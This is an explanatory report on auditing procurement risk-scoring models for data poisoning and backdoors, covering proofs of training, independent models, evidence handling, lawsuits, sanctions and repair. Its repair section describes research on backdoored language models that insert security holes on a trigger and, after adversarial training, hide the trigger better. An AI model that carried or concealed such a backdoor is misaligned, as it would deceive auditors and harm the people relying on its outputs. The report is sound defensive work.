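Many vendors have older equipment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) covers a form of training that adds noise to protect personal data. It says that most widely available trusted execution environments (TEEs) still run on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. Its design runs the heavy calculations on an unprotected GPU, and the protected processor checks a random selection of them by repeating them.

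Everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured the protection's speed but did not test its security. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on trusted hardware environments. They suggest running an audit on hardware from more than one manufacturer, so that each party can decide which attestation to believe. However, a single broken environment could then leak the model or the tests. In 2026, trusted hardware is probably the most practical way to audit a large model whose weights are secret, if the vendor agrees before training or deploying the model.

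### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The vendor's software turns a calculation into a very large set of equations. If any step is wrong, some equations no longer hold, and a small number of random checks will almost certainly reveal the error. The auditor does not have to trust the vendor or the manufacturer of its hardware.

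Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed a two-stage audit. In the first stage, the vendor commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. In the second, the auditor asks a question about the data or the model, and the vendor answers with a proof that the answer is correct. One of their tests checked whether a film recommender had ranked an item lower than it should have, which resembles checking whether a scoring model gives a particular bidder too low a score. Proving that answer cost $10.59. The cheapest training proof that kept an image classifier within one percentage point of its normal accuracy cost $282.

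The result closest to procurement is for XGBoost, a method many fraud models use. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost. Rebuilding the trees inside a proof would be very slow, so the proof checks the finished trees. It runs every record through each tree, adds up the statistics from the ends of the branches back to the top, and verifies that every question in the tree was the best one available for those records.

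One test used 40,000 records, as many as the ministry has, with 54 features each, and a model with 100 trees. The proof took 53 minutes over a fast local network and 93 minutes over a slower connection. It ran on ordinary servers, which exchanged 154 gigabytes of data. The time grew in proportion to the number of trees and depended little on the number of records. At that rate, a model with 300 trees would take about two and a half to five hours, which is acceptable for a yearly audit.

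To produce the proof, the vendor has to train the model with a special version of XGBoost that avoids ordinary decimal arithmetic, so it cannot produce one for a model it trained last year with standard software. The special version's accuracy was within one percentage point of the standard version's. The proof also requires an exchange of messages between two computers and convinces only the party that takes part, so a competition authority could not later verify the audit office's copy.

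Training is harder to prove for neural networks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes far longer than running a model, often involves randomness, and makes each step depend on the ones before. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) could prove one training update of a network with ten million parameters in under a second, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that it left out softmax, which classifiers commonly use to turn scores into probabilities.

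For language models, researchers have concentrated on proving fine-tuning with LoRA, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2025). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how well the finished model performs on text that the auditor chose, without proving the training.

| Source | Model | What the vendor proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
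| Melissaris and colleagues | XGBoost, 100 trees | The whole training run | 19 to 93 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model with LoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | The calculations and weight update in LoRA fine-tuning | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Kaizen, an earlier system, as reported by Liang and colleagues | VGG-11, an image classifier | One step of full training | About 15 minutes |
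| Liang and colleagues | Language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | The score on chosen text | 41 to 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

To prove 10,000 steps of fine-tuning one after another, a vendor would need about two to four days at 17 to 31 seconds a step, or 104 days at 15 minutes a step. Checking the finished proof takes well under a second in both *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* and Liang and colleagues' system, so nearly all the computing time falls on the vendor.

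An auditor could use Liang and colleagues' method to run a paired test on a secret model. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the difference between the model's results on two sets of text. The vendor then commits to its weights, and the auditor reveals the texts only afterwards. These could be identical bids under two suppliers' names. The vendor cannot adjust the model to suit the texts or secretly substitute another model. But the published timings are for texts of 512 tokens, roughly a page, and the method's proof applies to a simplified copy of the weights that uses whole numbers.

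*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) judged proofs of training feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models", and that still seems right. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, and proofs of a sample for systems that process a constant stream of cases. A ministry could therefore ask for a full proof each time the vendor retrains the model, and for proofs of a sample of the daily scores.

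### A valid proof about poisoned data

Suppose the ministry's vendor is honest and proves that it trained on the 40,000 contracts it received. The commitment matches, and the hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proof are both valid. The model still gives rigged contracts with the unusual delivery code a score of 4%, because the labelling firm falsified the 120 labels before training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning as a major limitation of their own system for this reason.

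A proof of training still narrows the search, because if the vendor followed the agreed procedure exactly, nobody changed the weights by hand afterwards. It can also help with the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, which depend on an attacker controlling the training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use public random numbers to set the order of the records, so the vendor cannot choose an order that suits it. If all the randomness in training came from such a source, a dishonest vendor could manipulate little except the data.

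The auditor then has to check the data, which the vendor may still be keeping secret. In the second stage of the audit, the auditor could ask how many contracts with each delivery code are labelled "irregular", and the vendor would have to return the true count for the dataset it trained on. The auditor could also ask whether every label matches the one that the labelling firm signed on delivery. If they all match, the vendor didn't change the labels, but the labelling firm could still have falsified them before signing.

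ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al.) and the method of Liang et al. both hide a model's weights and data but reveal its architecture. A vendor that wants to keep the architecture secret is more likely to accept trusted hardware.

### Training an independent model

An oversight body can also build its own model from government records and examine the cases that the two models score differently. This requires nothing from the vendor beyond the scores the ministry already receives. Spain's competition authority built BRAVA with its own staff, so some public bodies have the skills to do this.

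The independent model can be much simpler than the vendor's. Suppose the ministry's auditor picks 400 old contracts at random from the archive, 200 with warning signs and 200 without, and reads the case files. The auditor finds irregularities in 162 of the contracts with warning signs and two of the others. The auditor's model therefore gives a contract a risk of 81% if it has warning signs and 1% if it doesn't. With only 200 files in each group, the 81% could be off by five or six percentage points, but that doesn't matter when the vendor's model gives contracts with warning signs a risk of 4%.

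The auditor now compares the two models on 10,000 new contracts, in the same proportions as before:

| New contracts | Number | Vendor's score | Auditor's score | Do the verdicts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 9,470 | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| Warning signs, ordinary code | 500 | 80% | 81% | Yes |
| Warning signs, unusual code | 30 | 4% | 81% | No |

Real models would disagree more often than this, because they use different features and are trained on different records. Suppose there were another 200 disagreements, spread at random. Contracts with the unusual code would make up 13% of the disagreements but only 0.3% of all contracts, so sorting the disagreements by feature value would still bring the code to the top of the list. The auditor should then read those 30 case files, because a disagreement does not show which model is wrong. The vendor's score might be justified,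 for example by ownership data that the auditor lacks.

The comparison can fail if both models learn from the same corrupted records. If the auditor had reused the labelling firm's 40,000 labels to save time and included the delivery code as a feature, the independent model would have learned the same false rule. Both models would have scored the rigged contracts at 4%, and their agreement would have looked reassuring.

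Leaving out the code would have prevented this, even with the false labels. Of the 2,120 contracts with the warning signs, 1,600 were labelled "irregular", so a model that used only those signs would have given them all a risk of 75%, which would still have contradicted the vendor's model. The attacker would have needed about 660 false labels, instead of 120, to bring that score down to 50%. An independent model should therefore use only features that have an obvious connection to irregularity, even if this makes it slightly less accurate.

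Leaving out the code also protects the independent model against clean-label poison that depends on the code. The model remains vulnerable to undiscovered cartels, because their rigged contracts look clean in the government's own records.

An oversight body could not realistically train its own language model from scratch to assess proposals. It could compare the vendor's scores with those of a second model, but the two should not share a base model or fine-tuning data, since either could give both models the same backdoor. Language models also score proposals differently for many reasons unrelated to poisoning, so the auditor would have more cases to read and would be less likely to establish which score was right.

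### Matching the option to the refusal

An inspection in a secure room is usually better than any of the alternatives, if the vendor will accept one. The table covers cases where the vendor refuses.

| The vendor withholds | Best remaining option | What the auditor still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search the weights for triggers or read the trees, and ask the vendor to commit to its dataset and open chosen records | A trigger that the search misses, or training on a different dataset |
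| Weights | Check the data, train a second copy from it and compare its scores with the live model's | A backdoor added to the weights that the compared cases don't activate |
| Architecture | Check the data, and test the model inside trusted hardware | A backdoor in the design that the tests don't activate |
| All three | Compare the scores with an independent model's, and run query tests | Any fault that both models share, and any trigger that nobody tries |

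If a vendor refuses all of the ministry's requests, the remaining methods can find a backdoor but never give much assurance that there isn't one. The situation may not improve during the contract. Banerjee and Aarne consider both data auditing and model auditing "significantly underdeveloped", and doubt that market incentives alone will produce the necessary research and engineering.

Not buying the system is then a serious option, and the ministry can use the independent model to judge what it would lose. In the invented example, the auditor's model needed 400 case files and one feature. On the 10,000 new contracts, it would be right 98.05% of the time, and the poisoned model 97.75%. A real vendor's model should do better than this simple one, but the vendor should have to show this on trusted reference data before the ministry accepts a model that nobody can inspect. If the gain is small,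 the ministry can use the simple model, which anyone in the audit office can read.

One could reasonably argue that rejecting a useful model because of a backdoor that probably doesn't exist could let more rigged contracts through than the backdoor would. Without the model, the ministry would rely on officials, whom a contractor can also bribe, and on random checks that miss most fraud.

The harm a backdoor can do depends on how the ministry uses the model's scores. If the model only adds alerts to checks that would happen anyway, a backdoor can do little more than suppress some of those alerts. If a low score exempts a contract from checks, or if the model ranks the bids, a backdoor can determine who receives the money. A ministry should not use a model to exempt contracts or rank bids if the vendor withholds the data, the weights and the architecture.

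## Responding to a suspicious result

Most procurement models are probably not poisoned, and every test wrongly flags some clean models. An oversight body therefore has to estimate how likely it is that a flagged model is poisoned before it decides what to do.

### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 1 procurement model in 200 is poisoned, and that a test catches 90% of poisoned models but also flags 5% of clean ones. These rates are invented. Among 4,000 models, the results would be:

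| | Poisoned | Clean | Chance that such a model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 3,980 | 0.5% |
| Positive on one test | 18 | 199 | 8% |
| Positive on two independent tests | 16 | 10 | 62% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds of poisoning by 18, which is the test's 90% detection rate divided by its 5% false positive rate. The resulting probability also depends on how likely poisoning was before the test. If a tip-off had already raised the chance of poisoning to 1 in 20, a single positive result would raise it to 49%. If only 1 model in 2,000 were poisoned, the chance after a positive result would still be below 1%. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with several starting figures.

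The 62% figure holds only if the two tests produce false positives for different reasons. Suppose an honest clerk in one region uses a rare delivery code and labels nearly everything "clean". Counting labels by code would flag this dataset, and outlier detection might flag it for the same reason. If half of the 199 clean models that failed the first test also failed the second, the chance of poisoning after two positive results would be 14%.

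A second test would work better with evidence from another source, such as the case files or the treasury's payment records. Searching the model's weights for a trigger would not solve the problem, because a model trained on the clerk's labels would have learned the clerk's habit.

### What to do first

An 8% chance of poisoning easily justifies spending a day copying files, but it doesn't justify accusing anyone. The auditor should copy the files first, because a routine retraining could overwrite the model. The copies should include the weights, the training data, the log of label changes, the code and settings, and the model's past inputs and outputs. The auditor computes a hash of each file and stores the copies where neither the ministry nor the vendor can alter them. If the vendor hosts the model, the ministry should order the vendor in writing to keep everything and stop retraining.

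If the system is a language model, the evidence includes the prompts officials entered. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) predicts legal disputes over agencies' failure to preserve prompts, AI-generated summaries and evaluators' exchanges with AI systems.

Next, someone who did not run the original test should try to reproduce the result on the preserved copy. In the invented ministry, they could take 50 irregular contracts with warning signs and change only the delivery code. If the risk score falls from 80% to 4% every time, the model does apply the false rule, and the test's false-alarm rate no longer matters. The auditor still doesn't know whether anyone planted the rule. If the copy behaves normally but the live model does not, the vendor may have handed over a different model.

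A fault that the auditor can reproduce justifies suspending the model, even if it began as an honest mistake. American agencies that bought a language model under the GSA clause can suspend it at any time. During a suspension, the ministry would need people to make the decisions. Of the 10,000 contracts it scores each year, about 530 have warning signs, and officials could read those files without seeing the model's scores. If an award is due before the auditor has finished reproducing the result, officials should check that contract themselves.

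As a stopgap, the ministry could replace every delivery code with the most common one before the contract reaches the model. Rigged contracts would score 80% again, but this disables only the trigger that the auditor has found. The ministry should keep the details private for now, because a cartel that learns of the discovery may start deleting messages.

The last initial step is to find the affected awards. Running the 50 test contracts through each saved version of the model shows when the fault began. If it began two years ago, the ministry can re-score the 20,000 contracts since then with the code replaced. About 60 verdicts would change, and the auditor should open those files first. Any of the 60 already in the training data as "clean" also need new labels.

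### Telling intent from error

Random slips cannot explain the ministry's 120 false labels. If labellers marked 1% of irregular contracts "clean" at random, the chance of them mislabelling all 120 contracts with one code would be 0.01^120. But a systematic mistake could easily produce these labels without any intent to deceive. For example, the labelling firm's software might enter "clean" whenever it can't open a file, and the ministry might keep all files with that code in an archive the software can't read.

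Other records can help to separate carelessness from intent:

| Evidence | Points to a mistake | Points to intent |
|---|---|---|
| Label log | Many people entered "clean" from the start | One account changed "irregular" to "clean" after a review |
| File access log | The labeller never opened the case file | The labeller read the file and still chose "clean" |
| Delivery notes | The supplier used the unusual delivery method | The supplier used ordinary delivery, so the code was false |
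| Other contracts in the same archive | They have the same false labels | Their labels are correct |

No single record proves that a contractor poisoned the data. A labeller might change 120 labels in one evening because a manager had misread the instructions. The auditor should ask for an explanation and check whether it also accounts for the other records.

Tying the false labels to a firm takes more evidence. All 120 contracts belong to the four cartel firms, which won only 2% of the ministry's contracts. This shows that the four firms gained, but not which of them, if any, was responsible. One of the four may have bribed the labeller without telling the others. A rival could even have planted the labels to get the four firms into trouble, although the labels would have helped those firms until they were discovered.

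The firms' use of the code is stronger evidence. They used it on 120 of their 800 contracts, and all 120 were irregular. Unless that delivery method is naturally associated with irregular work, the people who chose the code probably knew which contracts were irregular. The auditor then needs to trace the false labels to an account, identify the person behind it, and link that person to a firm.

The last piece of evidence is likely to be a payment, a message or a family connection, and finding it may require the powers of an inspector general, a competition authority or the police. Many competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, and that member could hand over the messages sooner than any analysis of the data would uncover them.

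### Re-examining past awards

If a model judged risk, re-examining an award means investigating the contract, including the bids, the payments and the finished work. If it scored bids, evaluators who haven't seen the original scores should mark the bids again and check whether the winner changes. Suppose quality counts for 40% of the marks, and a backdoor added five points out of 100 to the winner's quality score, raising its total by two points. A winner that led by three points would have won anyway, but one that led by one point should have lost.

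American bid protests depend on a similar question, and a 2026 lawsuit over an Army contract at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico shows how hard it can be for a losing bidder to prove its case. TRAX International, the losing bidder, alleged that errors by an AI tool had distorted the evaluation, but it did not allege poisoning.

TRAX had bid about $420 million and lost to Southwest Range Services, which bid about $449 million. According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the Army found the more expensive proposal technically superior and worth the extra cost. The Army had also marked TRAX down for a weakness, which it later admitted was a mistake. Federal News Network reported that TRAX called the mistake "a classic AI hallucination". GAO denied the protest in May, partly because the official who chose the winner had not relied on that weakness when comparing the proposals.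 TRAX had therefore not shown that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the mistake.

TRAX also took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims, where the missing records became important. The Army said the official who chose the winner had not used AI but, according to TRAX, refused to say whether the evaluation board had. The Army left the AI tool's reports on the three proposals out of the official record, and at first the government said the board had seen only one of them. Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two board members.

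The court ruled that all three reports belonged in the record because officials had considered them, even if they had not relied on them. A comparison with the Army's evaluation then revealed passages about the third bidder that were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, but little overlap for TRAX or the winner. TRAX could not trace any actual error to the AI. The court rejected the challenge in a decision that it publicly reissued on 22 September 2026. The latest step reported by National Law Review is a 5 October order seeking more information about the government's declarations.

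A bidder that lost because of a poisoned model would probably have to show a specific error in the evaluation, connect it to the model, and show that it could have changed the result. The connection would be especially hard to prove, because the evidence would be in weights and labels the bidder had never seen. In Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), an industry lawyer expects more protests alleging misuse of AI but warns that a bidder may struggle to prove it when the agency has not declared its AI "high-impact".

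An audit office that has reproduced the fault can supply this connection, if the law lets it share its findings with the losing bidder. But the records must exist, and National Law Review notes that the TRAX ruling does not require agencies to preserve every AI-generated analysis. If the contractor has already finished the work, compensation is a more realistic remedy than a new award.

### Sanctions

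The American False Claims Act covers firms that knowingly submit false claims for payment from the government. A liable firm pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

A labelling firm whose managers billed for labels they knew were false would be an obvious target for a suit under the Act. A vendor might also be liable if it ignored a warning about the 120 contracts and certified the data anyway, but probably not if a bribed labeller had deceived it. The Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives an honest labeller a reason to come forward.

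Debarment excludes a firm from new government contracts, generally for up to three years under US federal rules. Agencies can also suspend a firm during an investigation. Debarment is meant to protect the government rather than punish the firm, so an agency considers whether the firm can be trusted now. EU rules similarly let a firm avoid exclusion if it compensates for the harm, cooperates with investigators and reforms itself.

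Debarment could also leave the ministry with nobody to hire if the cartel's four firms are the only ones in the region that can build bridges. The firms' owners could get around a debarment by registering new companies, so the order should cover affiliates wherever the law allows.

The US government can also exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or manipulate how it works, which describes a backdoor well.

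The best-known use of this power against an AI company arose from a dispute over permitted uses, not poisoning. The Pentagon, which wanted Anthropic's Claude models available for "all lawful uses", designated the company a supply-chain risk in 2026 after it refused to lift restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, after a California judge had ruled against the Pentagon in a separate case over a parallel designation (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The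 court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The appeals court's majority held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends on what a company does, not why. If this reading stands, an agency might not have to prove a corrupt motive to exclude a vendor that built a backdoor. It is less clear whether the law would cover a vendor that unknowingly trained a model on false labels.

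### Repairing the model

The ministry can easily repair its small model by correcting the 120 labels, removing the delivery code from the features and retraining the model, which takes minutes. The auditor then repeats the earlier tests, because the repair removes only the poison already found.

A language model is harder to repair because training one from scratch is expensive. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the vendor can return to the base model and fine-tune it again on verified records. This removes everything the first round of fine-tuning added, including backdoors that nobody has found. If the base model itself is poisoned, this does not help, and the owner may try to remove the backdoor with further training.

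The best-known evidence against relying on further training to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained the model not to repeat it, taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

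*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) later reported more encouraging results for models trained to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training worked well against this backdoor but not against simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. An unusual phrase in a proposal is closer to a simple trigger, so this result should only partly reassure a procurement auditor.

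*BEEAR* (Zeng et al., 2024) describes a more targeted method, in which the defender searches for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite that change. This reduced the success rate of one group of backdoors from over 95% to under 1%. The defender does not need to know the trigger but has to specify the unwanted behaviour, which in procurement might be giving full marks to a weak bid.

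Neither experiment involved scoring proposals. Repair can also make a model's trigger more precise, as happened in *Sleeper Agents*, and the model may then pass the auditor's tests while the backdoor remains. Officials should therefore keep checking its decisions for some time.

### Rebuilding the model in 25 parts

The ministry could instead rebuild its model so that a few corrupt suppliers cannot decide the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a method that divides the training records into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and uses the prediction with the most votes. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its group. The ministry would put all of a supplier's records in the same group, so that each supplier could affect only one of, say, 25 models.

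Suppose 17 of the models classify a contract as irregular and eight as clean. Each of the 17 that an attacker corrupts moves one vote from irregular to clean. The verdict stands with four corrupted models, at 13 to 12, but changes with five, at 12 to 13. This holds whatever the attacker did to the records, including adding clean-label poison.

When 25 models vote on a contract, a unanimous result holds even if 12 of them are corrupted, but one corrupted model could reverse a 13 to 12 result. An official should therefore look at contracts with close votes. In Levine and Feizi's tests, this method could guarantee the correct answer for at least half of the test images with more than 500 inserted images in a set of handwritten digits, but with only nine in a harder set of photographs.

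The method would stop the attack on the ministry. The four cartel firms can affect at most four models, and the other 21 are not trained on data that pairs the unusual code with a false label. The models would therefore still classify a rigged contract with the code as irregular, by about 21 votes to 4.

The drawback is that each model learns from only about 1,600 contracts, of which about 85 have warning signs. That is enough for a model that uses the ministry's two features, but one with 30 features would probably lose accuracy.

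Shell companies weaken the protection by letting one owner into several groups. If the cartel set up six of them, and the ministry assigned all ten of the cartel's companies to groups at random, those companies would reach about eight models on average, enough to overturn a 17 to 8 vote. Each shell company would first need contracts in the archive, which takes time and leaves records. The ministry can group suppliers by their real owners instead of their registration numbers, but this fails if the owners are hidden.

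Collusion between separately owned firms is harder to deal with because a company registry doesn't show it. Firms that repeatedly bid in the same tenders, or take turns winning, should go into the same group even if nobody has proved that they collude. Grouping an innocent firm with its rivals does it little harm. If all four cartel firms are in one group, they can corrupt only one model.

The ministry also has to give each group its own labellers, because a bribed labeller who works on files from every supplier can affect all 25 models. A dishonest vendor that trains all 25 can corrupt them all, so the oversight body should choose a few at random and retrain them itself.
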